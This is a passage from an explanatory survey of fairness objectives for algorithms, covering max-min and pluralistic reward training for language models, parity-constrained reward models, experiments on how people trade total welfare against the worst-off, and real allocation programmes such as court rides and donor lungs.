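Their remedy is to learn some features of good answers from everyone's ratings, and to use each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups put 20% of their weight on correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority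 wanted elaborate step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
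| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped in every test on reviews. In mathematics it helped a lot when the minority was tiny but hurt slightly once the minority reached 15%. The groups there had little in common beyond correctness, so the majority's ratings were probably useful only when the minority had almost none of its own. The scores for separate rewards are also erratic (0.239 at 1% but 0.137 at 5%), which suggests that chance in training affects the results too.

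One lemma in the theory behind the method is too strong. It bounds the error in every group's reward in terms of the size of the whole dataset, however small the group. The bound would therefore apply even to a group with no ratings, whose weights can't be estimated.

### Whether groups' rewards are comparable

Max-min depends on which group has the lowest reward, but ratings determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group is worst-off. The average does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average by the same amount for every model.

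Suppose each prompt has a short and a long answer, and the starting model gives each half the time. The first group assigns rewards of 2 to short answers and 0 to long ones, while the second assigns 0 to short answers and 1 to long ones. With β = 1, the first group's ideal model would give short answers 88% of the time and the second group's 27%. The best shared model depends on where each group's reward scale starts.

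| Objective | Convention | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Each group's lowest reward is 0 | 33% |
| Max-min | The same, plus 1 for the second group | 67% |
| Max-min | Each group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting model | 50% |
| Max-min | Each group's best attainable score is 0 | 60% |
| Average | Any constants added to either group | 62% |

Every row fits the same ratings, so a developer who chooses a convention is making a moral choice about the groups. The tilted objective also compares levels, so it would have the same problem at any λ above zero if it used these rewards as negative losses.

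Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, recognise part of the difficulty. If one reward is lower than the others for every answer, they note, max-min training largely ignores the others. They therefore subtract from each group's reward the quantity

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_u/\beta}\right]$$

This is the highest score, after the penalty, that the group could get from a model trained for it alone. The subtraction makes every group's best attainable score zero, as in the fourth row of the table. The normalised reward then equals β log(π_u/π_ref), where π_u is the group's ideal model, and so the group's score under any shared model π is

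$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$$

Max-min therefore selects the model that minimizes the largest departure from any group's ideal. The "worst-off" group is now the one that gives up most by sharing a model. This is a defensible idea of fairness, but it isn't Rawls's, because a group gets no priority for being badly served even by its own ideal model.

Even with an agreed zero point, different groups' rewards may not be in comparable units. A large difference in reward means that raters chose consistently, which may be because they cared a lot or because the question was easy. If half of a group strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the group's rewards for A and B are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation doesn't solve this, and it also discards any real difference in how much the groups care.

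Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group under max-min is always the one whose ideal model spreads its answers most evenly. This can't be true for arbitrary rewards, because subtracting a large constant from another group's rewards makes that group the worst-off without changing its ideal model. Where a convention does make the claim true, max-min has the awkward result of giving priority to the group with the mildest or most divided preferences, as in the first row of the table.

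### Combining models after training

Once Wang and colleagues have a model for each preference, they can find the max-min solution without further reinforcement learning. The best shared model multiplies the probabilities that the separate models give to an answer, each raised to a power:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_{u}\pi_u(y\mid x)^{\alpha_u}$$

A short search finds the powers, which are non-negative and sum to one. In the example with short and long answers, they are about 0.47 and 0.53. The developer has to keep every separate model in memory and repeat the search whenever someone adds a preference.

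The experiments used Qwen 2.5-7B, with three aims (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of groups of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the lowest of the three win rates.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of the three models | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

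MPO has the highest minimum in both columns, though at β = 0.1 it does worse than the starting model on one aim. More surprisingly, an equal mix, which doesn't prioritize the worst aim, matched or beat MaxMin-RLHF on the minimum, which MaxMin-RLHF is designed to maximize. The comparison isn't clean, because MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models and MPO used models trained directly on preference data. Still, it suggests that the quality of the rewards and the training can matter more than whether the objective is an average or a minimum.

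Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, cover the range between those two objectives. They combine m rewards with the formula

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1$$

which ranks outcomes in the same way as alpha-fairness with α = 1 − p, and likewise needs positive numbers and an agreed zero. Xiong and Singh's theory supplies the zero by assuming that some known baseline model earns the same average reward on every aim. When they instead optimised the formula directly and replaced negative rewards with zero, the results were worse than their own method's in all ten settings they tried.

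Their method starts from a target set, the reward combinations for which the formula reaches some level c. In each round it finds the combination in this set nearest to the current one and gives more weight to the aims that fall furthest short of it. The developer then only has to maximize a weighted sum of rewards in each round, which can be done by combining existing models. The level c acts as a floor, so the method approximates max-min only if c is close to the highest minimum that any model can reach.

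The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF on LLaMA2-7B was mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.03 with the new method and −0.14 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.10 with the new method and 1.15 with MaxMin-RLHF. Xiong and Singh nonetheless describe their results as better overall. They also simulated two groups that combined the aims differently. In seven of ten settings, their method came closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did.

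A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and alter only how it picks its actions. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in simulated environments, not for language models. A separate network estimates how much each action would improve a generalised Gini score, which gives the most weight to the worst-off objective. The method then multiplies the agent's probability of taking each action by an exponential of that estimate. The network needs as input the amount each objective has received so far, because with two objectives, for example, the next unit should go to whichever has received less.

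In a simulation of two endangered species, this raised the smaller population more than training on the Gini score from the start. It barely improved the worst-off objective in a harvesting game with four crops.

| Agent (trained with the PPO algorithm) | Total reward | Lowest crop reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on total reward | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini score | 483 | 52.12 |

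The original agent got nearly all its reward from one crop. The adjustment couldn't make it harvest the others, probably because multiplying a tiny probability by a moderate number leaves it tiny. Training on the Gini score wasn't reliable either, and the lowest crop reward stayed below 0.1 with two other learning algorithms. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one network to produce a fair policy for any weighting of the objectives, so users can choose a weighting after training.

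### Parity constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, take the opposite approach and constrain the reward model. Each pair of answers comes with a demographic label, such as the rater's sex. Training fits the ratings as well as possible while keeping certain averages nearly equal across groups. It does this using multipliers that rise when the gaps are too large.

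Their version of demographic parity equalises, across groups, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. It therefore requires equal agreement with each group, which is closer to equal accuracy than to equal selection rates. They also use a version of equalised odds and a criterion they call counterfactual fairness, which requires parity among people who share another attribute, such as age, but doesn't involve causes.

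Like other equality constraints, this one can lead to levelling down, since it allows 60% agreement with both groups but not 90% with one and 70% with the other. The problem is worst when the groups disagree about every pair. If one reward serves both groups, agreement with one is then 100% minus agreement with the other, so parity means 50% for each. When the pairs are otherwise alike, the best-fitting reward that satisfies parity gives every answer the same score, and the language model learns nothing from it. Separate rewards would record what each group wants, and max-min training could use them to look for a compromise.

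The constraint comes with a guarantee that MaxMin-RLHF lacks. With high probability, the gap between groups in the population is at most the chosen tolerance plus two error terms, one that shrinks with more computation and one proportional to one over the square root of the smallest group's size. The guarantee does not bound how well the reward model serves anyone. Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that a fairer reward leads to a language model that is no less fair, up to a small error. Their proof sketch relies on the claim that optimising a fairer reward cannot produce a less fair model. This claim is doubtful because the constraint covers only answers in the training pairs, and optimisation may favour answers unlike any of them.

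The experiments used reward models trained on PRISM, a collection of ratings from people whose demographic attributes were recorded. The models were tested on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the bias score measures how often a model relies on a stereotype.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | "Counterfactual fairness" |
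|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM itself. The results also can't show whether this approach is fairer than the max-min methods, because BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in the questions, while the max-min methods try to improve whether raters from different groups get answers they like.

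### When nobody knows the groups

MPO and the shared-feature method assume that the developer knows which group each rating comes from. Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier or a language model could guess missing demographic labels, but if the guesses are incorrect, a constraint based on them equalises the wrong averages.

MaxMin-RLHF can instead find groups from the ratings. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best fits that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the Tulu2 experiments, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. However, the raters were copies of GPT-4 following one of two fixed instructions, and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups. Real raters are less consistent, and if the developer asks for two groups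 when there are three, the algorithm may merge the smallest group with another and average their preferences.

As with the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, groups found without labels are not necessarily disadvantaged. Max-min gives each group the same protection whatever its size, so a few raters who enjoy abusive answers could become the "worst-off" group and pull the model towards their preferences. A pooled reward would give those raters little weight, but it also gives little weight to a minority with a legitimate complaint.

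## Surveys and laboratory studies of the trade-offs people choose

Every objective described so far contains a number that training cannot set, such as λ, a welfare weight or a coefficient on the maximum loss. A designer who doesn't want to make up this number can try to find out what people prefer. For that to work, people need fairly stable preferences about how to trade the total good against the good of the worst-off, and the designer has to decide whose preferences to use.

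### Dividing money in the laboratory

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, collected 1,697 decisions from 467 people in 29 games. In the typical game, player B chose between two pairs of payments, each with one amount for herself and one for player A. In the model they fitted, B gives A's payment a weight of ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind, and gives the remaining weight to her own payment. If the payments are π_A and π_B, B's utility can be rewritten as

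$$(1-\rho-\sigma)\,\pi_B+\sigma\,(\pi_A+\pi_B)+(\rho-\sigma)\min(\pi_A,\pi_B)$$

Apart from self-interest, this preference gives weight σ to the total payment (the utilitarian good) and ρ − σ to the lowest payment (the Rawlsian good). The two trade off at a constant rate, as in the weighted sum that never selects model B. In *Social Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper, Charness and Rabin (2000) called such preferences "quasi-maximin" because people make sacrifices to help everyone, but especially those with the least.

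When A had done nothing to provoke B, ρ was large and σ was close to zero. Taken literally, this means that B cared about her own payment and the lowest payment but not about the total. But σ applies only when B is the poorer player, so B would have to give up money to help someone richer. A low σ may therefore reflect ordinary self-interest, which a designer would not have when dividing benefits among other people. Even so, about half of the subjects gave up money to help a richer player when the sacrifice was small and raised the total payment.

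The evidence about equality is clearer. Few subjects gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payment, and only a minority lowered it even when doing so was free. This supports objectives that help the worst-off over objectives that penalize inequality. Charness and Rabin do not claim to have refuted theories of inequality aversion, whose defenders say the theories require only about 40% of people to be averse to inequality.

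B's concern for A also fell when A had behaved selfishly. The tilted objective does not depend on how someone came to be badly off, so a λ estimated from games without provocation may not describe people's views when they blame the worst-off for their situation.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) estimated a separate trade-off for each subject in *Individual Preferences for Giving*. Subjects chose payments from graphs, and the researchers varied how much it cost to give. In one version, each subject divided a budget between themselves and two strangers, which also showed how the subject traded one stranger's payment against the other's. This version is the closest of these designs to the position of someone choosing an algorithm's objective.

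Suppose a subject has 100 tokens to divide between two strangers, and a token is worth $1 to the first and $2 to the second. A utilitarian gives every token to the second, who receives $200. A Rawlsian gives each of them about $67. Someone who gives them $50 and $100 is in between, and her choice with a second budget of 200 tokens can show whether alpha-fairness or the exponential formula describes her. She gives them $100 and $200 under alpha-fairness, which keeps the ratio between the payments the same, and about $117 and $167 under the exponential formula, which keeps the difference the same.

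The 2005 working paper reports that the theory of consumer demand explained subjects' choices very well, and that their preferences ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian to perfectly selfish. Many people therefore seem to have a consistent trade-off, at least within one experiment, but these trade-offs differ so much that no single number describes everyone.

### Maximising the average above a floor

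Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income without knowing which incomes they would receive. According to Charness and Rabin, the groups tended to choose the highest total income that kept every individual above a floor. This result is awkward for both Rawls and Harsanyi. It is also awkward for Rigobon, because the groups cared about the average and the worst-off but expressed that preference as a constraint, the form he criticises.

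A steeply curved objective might describe their choices equally well. To test this, suppose a group sets an income floor of 15 and faces two choices, each between pairs of incomes for two people.

| Choice between | Higher average | A floor of 15 selects |
|---|---|---|
| (15, 45) and (14, 50) | (14, 50) | (15, 45) |
| (20, 40) and (15, 46) | (15, 46) | (15, 46) |

The tilted objective, with losses measured as income below some ceiling, matches the first choice only if λ is above about 0.049 and the second only if λ is below about 0.007, so no single λ fits both. Alpha-fairness cannot fit both either, since the first choice requires an α above 1 and the second an α below 1. In both formulas, the priority given to poorer people varies smoothly across all incomes, while the group's concern is concentrated at 15.

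An objective with a sharp bend at 15 fits the choices better. If the score is total income minus k for each unit by which anyone falls short of 15, any k above 4 produces both choices. The lender's penalty on the part of the maximum loss above 3.5 works the same way. The groups' agreements are therefore good evidence against describing such people with one λ, but they don't rule out describing them with some objective.

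An experimenter could tell a strict floor from a large k only by offering a tiny shortfall in exchange for an enormous gain. Someone with a strict floor would choose (15, 15) over (14.9, 1,000), while someone with a k of 10 would choose the second. Most people would probably choose the second too, which would make the floor a convenient way to state a strong but finite preference. A floor is useful when a group has to agree, because its members can argue about an income of 15 more easily than about a k of 10.

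### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of unequal density and earned a bonus for each tree. The participant chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing it.

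In the first four studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than those who knew their field. The odds ratios in the two largest were 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that 72% of those behind the veil do so.

The researchers then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil did so again, even though they now stood to lose by it, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their field. Among participants who had first chosen to maximise the total, 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who knew their field repeated their choice.

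Attitudes to risk explained little of what people chose behind the veil, about 6.5% of the variation in the first study. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. This supports the earlier doubt about inferring aversion to inequality from answers about gambles. But the 51% is weaker evidence that fairness motivated the choices than it seems, because participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call that fair, whatever their original reason.

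The wording of the principles also mattered. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues showed participants charts of the results but called the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil had no statistically significant effect on the choice. That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the first study was about the same size and found a large one. The verbal descriptions may have helped people think about fairness, as the researchers suggest, or the word "disadvantaged" may have pushed them towards one answer.

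Participants could choose between only two principles, and neither was to maximise the harvest above a guaranteed minimum. Those who would have preferred this principle had to choose something else, so the studies do not contradict the findings of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such hybrid principles. A choice between two extremes also reveals very little about a person's rate of substitution, because everyone whose λ is above some threshold gives the same answer.

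### Advertising food assistance in two languages

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, gave people more options to choose from, based on a real budget. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance, spends about $400 a day on Google advertisements in San Diego. Spanish speakers cost more to reach. They make up 23% of adults below the poverty line there, but submitted only about 7% of applications under the default advertising settings. Experiments with the advertisements produced these estimates of daily applicants in the more expensive of two real scenarios.

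| Share of budget for Spanish advertisements | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The survey had 1,532 eligible American respondents, all Democrats or Republicans. Each compared six ways to spend the budget, choosing between the two options in each of the 15 possible pairs. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants in this scenario. In the cheaper scenario, the figures were 26% and 46%. Most people in both parties would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers.

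The same respondents seemed to express the opposite preference when asked whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers. Majorities in both parties chose the English speakers, whether there were three or six. A designer who asked only this question would conclude that the public wants to maximise applications.

The difference may be partly due to how many English speakers are lost for each Spanish speaker gained. In the table, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, or 2.9 for each one, while the direct question in that scenario was about giving up six. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most respondents also chose the English speakers when there were only three.

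Koenecke and colleagues note that many respondents preferred options in the middle of the range. Someone who placed a fixed value on each English speaker and each Spanish speaker would always choose one of the two ends. A falling marginal rate of substitution would explain a middle choice: a person may give up several English speakers for one Spanish speaker when there are only 3 Spanish speakers, but not when there are 10. The direct question doesn't include how many applicants of each kind there already are, so such a person could reasonably answer it either way. A survey meant to measure trade-offs should therefore present whole bundles rather than isolated swaps.

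Respondents may instead have treated 23% as the correct answer because the survey told them about it. Of the options in the pairs, Democrats most often chose the one nearest to 23%. Support for equity also depends heavily on context. In the same survey, only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported affirmative action at work. Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, finds that people generally judge public programmes intuitively, without calculating trade-offs, and that how they receive information is likely to affect their judgements.

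### Learning a welfare function from comparisons

A designer still has to turn the answers into a formula. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses the *power mean*, which Xiong and Singh used to combine rewards, and applies it to people's benefits. With equal weights, the power mean is the average when p is 1 and approaches the lowest benefit as p goes to minus infinity. Each comparison a policymaker makes narrows the range of possible values of p. If she prefers benefits of (1.8, 1.8) to (3, 1), her p is below about 0.26. If she also prefers (3, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), it is above −1.

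Policymakers make mistakes, especially when two options are almost equally good. The method therefore assumes that the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in the logarithm of the power mean. Reward models for chatbots are trained on a similar assumption about the people who rate answers. The number of comparisons needed does not grow with the number of people if everyone's weight is known, but it grows slightly faster than the number of people if the method must also learn each person's weight. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that the method could require too much computation for a whole country.

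Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 of the charity's stakeholders (donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations) valued each possible destination for a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues simulated a policymaker with a known p and known weights, generated noisy comparisons from her preferences, and tried to estimate p and the weights from those comparisons. Their estimates were more accurate with more data and less noise. This is evidence that the method can recover a power mean when a policymaker's preferences follow one, but because the policymaker was simulated, it isn't evidence that any real policymaker's preferences do.

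It recovered p less reliably at −1.62 than at 1.62. A p above 1 means a preference for inequality, so a designer who cares about the worst-off needs the less reliable half of the range. Strongly Rawlsian policymakers are hard to tell apart because the power mean changes little when p is already very negative. For benefits of (3, 1), it falls by 0.27 as p goes from 1 to 0 but by only 0.08 as p goes from −5 to −10. This does limited practical harm, because values of p that produce nearly the same scores will usually select the same policies.

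Choosing the wrong formula could do more harm. The method returns a best-fitting p for anyone, including a policymaker who maximises the average subject to a floor of 15, even though no p can reproduce both of her choices in the income example.

### Recovering welfare weights from past policies

People's past decisions can stand in for survey answers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, note that a programme can favour a household because the household gains more or because its gains count for more. Suppose a government ranks household X above household Y, and X would gain 3 from a transfer while Y would gain 2. The ranking is consistent with any welfare weight for X that is more than two-thirds of Y's. With thousands of ranked households, the method finds the weights that best fit all the resulting inequalities, allowing for some errors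 in the ranking.

They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month if their children attended school or the family visited a doctor regularly. The government phased the programme in at random, with 320 villages joining in 1998 and 186 in 2000. This allowed the researchers to use data on 6,642 households with children to estimate how much different kinds of household gained.

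The ranking gave indigenous households about 47% more priority than otherwise similar non-indigenous households. But indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, and once the method accounts for this, the ranking is consistent with a welfare weight 11.7% lower for them. With equal welfare weights, their priority would have been about four times that of similar non-indigenous households.

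The lower weight doesn't show that officials valued indigenous people less. It could come entirely from their not knowing who would gain most, since they ranked households with a score meant to identify poverty, before they could have known the experiment's results. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can distort the weights, and suggest that officials use the results to correct a policy that doesn't match their values. This use is sensible and safer than copying the weights into a new objective.

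The weights also depend on how the analyst measures a gain. Björkegren and colleagues use the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one. An extra peso therefore already counts for more in a poor household, before any extra weight is added. If they had measured gains in pesos, the weights on poor households would have had to be higher to express the same preference. The value of λ depends on the choice of measure in the same way.

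Some of the estimates are too imprecise to use. The best estimate for children's health implies that the government regarded a day of sickness as a benefit worth 8% of a day's consumption, which is implausible, although the margin of error includes sensible values. In 2021 the researchers surveyed 315 Mexican residents, who valued preventing a sick day at 34% of a day's consumption. The residents' welfare weights were mostly close to those implied by the policy, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out large differences.

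### Letting participants report their own weights

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, ask the people who will receive the resources about their preferences. In their main example, each person reports how much she values each item, how much she dislikes having less than others (α) and how much she dislikes having more (β). The designer subtracts penalties for these dislikes from each person's utility and maximises the total across everyone.

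Suppose person 1 is better off than person 2, and the designer has one more item, worth 10 to person 1 and 8 to person 2. Giving it to person 1 instead of person 2 makes the total 2 higher but the gap between them 18 wider. If person 1 stays ahead either way, the designer gives the item to person 2 when the sum of person 1's β and person 2's α exceeds 2/18, or about 0.11.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in total utility is at most proportional to the strength of people's inequality aversion, and that this limit does not grow with the number of people. They assume that every α and β is below one-half, which also rules out levelling down because nobody's utility can then have a negative weight in the sum. But if n people want nearly the same things and the utilitarian optimum gives almost everything to one of them, that person's utility can fall to about 1/n of what it was.

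Person 2 can also improve her chance of getting the item by exaggerating her α, so the designer needs a way to encourage honest answers. The method also counts resentment of richer people as a reason to redistribute, while the experiments of Charness and Rabin suggest that concern for the poorest is the stronger motive. Participants could express that concern if the designer included the lowest utility in the list of possible objectives, as the general framework allows. But the designer still has a good deal of control over the result, because she writes the list and chooses to add up the answers.

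### Whose preferences count

When people disagree, averaging their λs or welfare weights can produce a number that none of them chose. A vote on bundles is often easier to defend. Suppose a utilitarian, a Rawlsian and a third person who prefers B vote on the lender's models. B beats A by two votes to one, because the Rawlsian prefers B's lower maximum, and beats C by two to one, because the utilitarian prefers B's lower average. In general, if each voter likes options less the further they are along the frontier from her favourite, the median favourite beats every other option. By this standard, the results of the survey about GetCalFresh are usable despite the gap between the parties, because fewer than half of each party wanted the most applicants possible, so that option was neither party's median favourite.

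The median still depends on who answers the survey. Koenecke and colleagues lacked the resources to translate it into Spanish or to target people who receive food assistance, though they consider these groups' views essential. The survey also found signs of partiality towards English speakers. In versions where English speakers were the more expensive group to reach, Republicans were still the most likely to favour recruiting as many of them as possible, though most Republicans did not. Some of the apparent preference for efficiency in the real scenarios may therefore have been a preference for English speakers, which a designer who counts every answer equally would also build into the objective.

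Asking only the people affected has the opposite problem, because they have a stake in the result, as person 2 does when she reports her α. A veil of ignorance reduces this bias by hiding what each person stands to gain. In the harvesting game, the researchers could create a real veil by assigning fields after the choice. A loan applicant already knows her income and debts, so a lender can only ask her to imagine that she doesn't.

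## Systems built on real cases, and the law

A designer who has chosen a trade-off still has to find the best decisions under it, often before she knows their effects. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) address both problems using records from a public defender's office in California.

### Rides to court in Santa Clara County

The Santa Clara County Public Defender Office represents tens of thousands of poor clients a year. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues considered a programme, like the one for the simulated city in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, that pays for these clients' rides to court. They used data on 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019, with the first two years used to predict who would miss a hearing in the third. They assumed that a ride costs $5 per mile and always gets the client to court.

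The obvious way to raise attendance is to rank clients by expected gain per dollar and fund rides in that order until the money runs out. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap, and Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than white clients. On a budget of about $80,000, this works out to an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

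The programme is a simulation. Its assumption that rides always work is optimistic, since Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite earlier evidence that untargeted rides may not improve attendance.

Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\sum_g w_g\,\left|\bar c_g-\bar c\right|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \bar c\le b$$

Here π is a policy, which gives each type of client some chance of each kind of help, and r is the value of the outcome. Average spending is c̄_g per client in group g and c̄ per client overall, b is the budget per client, and w_g is the weight on group g's spending gap. In the simplest version, r is 1 if the client appears in court and 0 otherwise. In a richer version, a ride has some value in itself, and both rides and appearances count for more if the client often encounters the police, because an arrest warrant for a missed hearing is then more likely to lead to jail.

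The budget is still a hard constraint because the office can't spend money it doesn't have. Equal spending, which a parity criterion would make a second constraint, is now part of the objective and can be traded off against appearances. At a weight of 0.004, narrowing one group's gap by a dollar counts as much as four appearances per 1,000 clients. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, a large enough finite weight makes spending exactly equal, so strict parity is an extreme case of this objective.

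The penalty is egalitarian, but it measures how much is spent on each group rather than how much the spending helps. If one group lives three times as far from the courthouse as another, equal spending per client buys the more distant group a third as many rides. A designer could instead penalise gaps in rides or in court appearances. The spending penalty is still unlikely to cause much levelling down here, because money withheld from one group can pay for rides in another.

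The problem is easy to solve because the expected value and the spending are both linear in the chances that the policy assigns. Only the absolute value of each group's gap is not linear, and a standard technique removes it. The designer adds a variable s_g for each group, requires the group's gap to lie between −s_g and s_g, and subtracts w_g s_g from the objective. Maximising then lowers s_g until it equals the size of the gap. The result is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it took 1 to 2 seconds with 1,000 types of client, 10 groups and 5 kinds of help. A squared penalty would be harder to solve, and with an arbitrary utility function the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

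If the only options are a ride or nothing, and each client belongs to one group, the best policy again sets a separate cut-off for each group, here on the gain per dollar. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compare such policies with common rules in an invented population. Assigning rides at random gives both groups equal shares but produces fewer appearances than a better-targeted policy with the same shares. A rule that equalises error rates is on the frontier, but at a point that suits a policymaker who weighs appearances against equal shares differently.

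### Learning the effects while running the programme

A new programme has no records of how much rides help, so the office has to experiment. Suppose there are 1,000 types of client and three kinds of help. If the office learns about each combination separately, the number of clients needed to guarantee a nearly optimal policy is roughly proportional to the number of combinations, 3,000. If the value of helping someone depends linearly on 20 features, the number needed is proportional to the square of the number of features, 400.

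These bounds are the same with or without the penalty on unequal spending, though they are upper bounds, and tighter ones might show a difference. The office can calculate exactly who gets the money under any policy, so the penalty adds nothing to learn. A penalty on unequal attendance would not have this advantage, because the office can only estimate attendance.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then simulated the learning process for white and Vietnamese clients, with a ride, a transit voucher or nothing as the options and an average budget of $5 per client. A randomised trial assigns help at random throughout. The adaptive methods solve the linear program again for each new client and shift towards whatever seems to work. One, *upper confidence bound*, uses optimistic estimates, so it keeps trying options with little data. Another, *Thompson sampling*, draws its estimates at random from the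 plausible range. In 2,000 runs with 1,000 clients each, both methods lost less utility than the trial during the experiment and learned better policies.

The penalty reduced the spending gap but left much of it in place. With no penalty, the upper confidence bound method spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average, and with a penalty weight of 0.004, it spent $2.21 less. With Thompson sampling, the penalty reduced the gap from $2.19 to $1.21.

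To find out what balance people want, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 136 Americans, sampled to match the census by sex, age and ethnicity. They described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, and asked how to divide rides to court. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances so that Black clients got more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides on average, though answers varied widely within each party. The sample is too small to set a weight, and half may have seemed the natural answer because the two groups were the same size.

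Whatever its objective, an algorithm can also choose only among the options that someone has listed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed hearings might keep more people out of jail than any way of allocating rides to court.

### A published score for donated lungs

The United States has used an explicit objective of this kind to allocate donor lungs since March 9, 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national organ-matching system, used to sort lung candidates into ranked classes. A patient just outside a class had to wait behind everyone in it. The OPTN now adds up each candidate's points and offers the lungs to whoever has the most, a system it calls *continuous distribution*. Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes the new system as having no hard geographic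 boundaries. Distance lowers a patient's score, but other factors can make up for it.

People designed this score rather than training an algorithm to learn it, but two of its inputs, expected survival with and without a transplant, come from statistical models. The system therefore makes predictions first and applies value judgments afterwards, as Rambachan and colleagues recommend. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and a revised set that the OPTN has since adopted.

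| Factor | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that make donors hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
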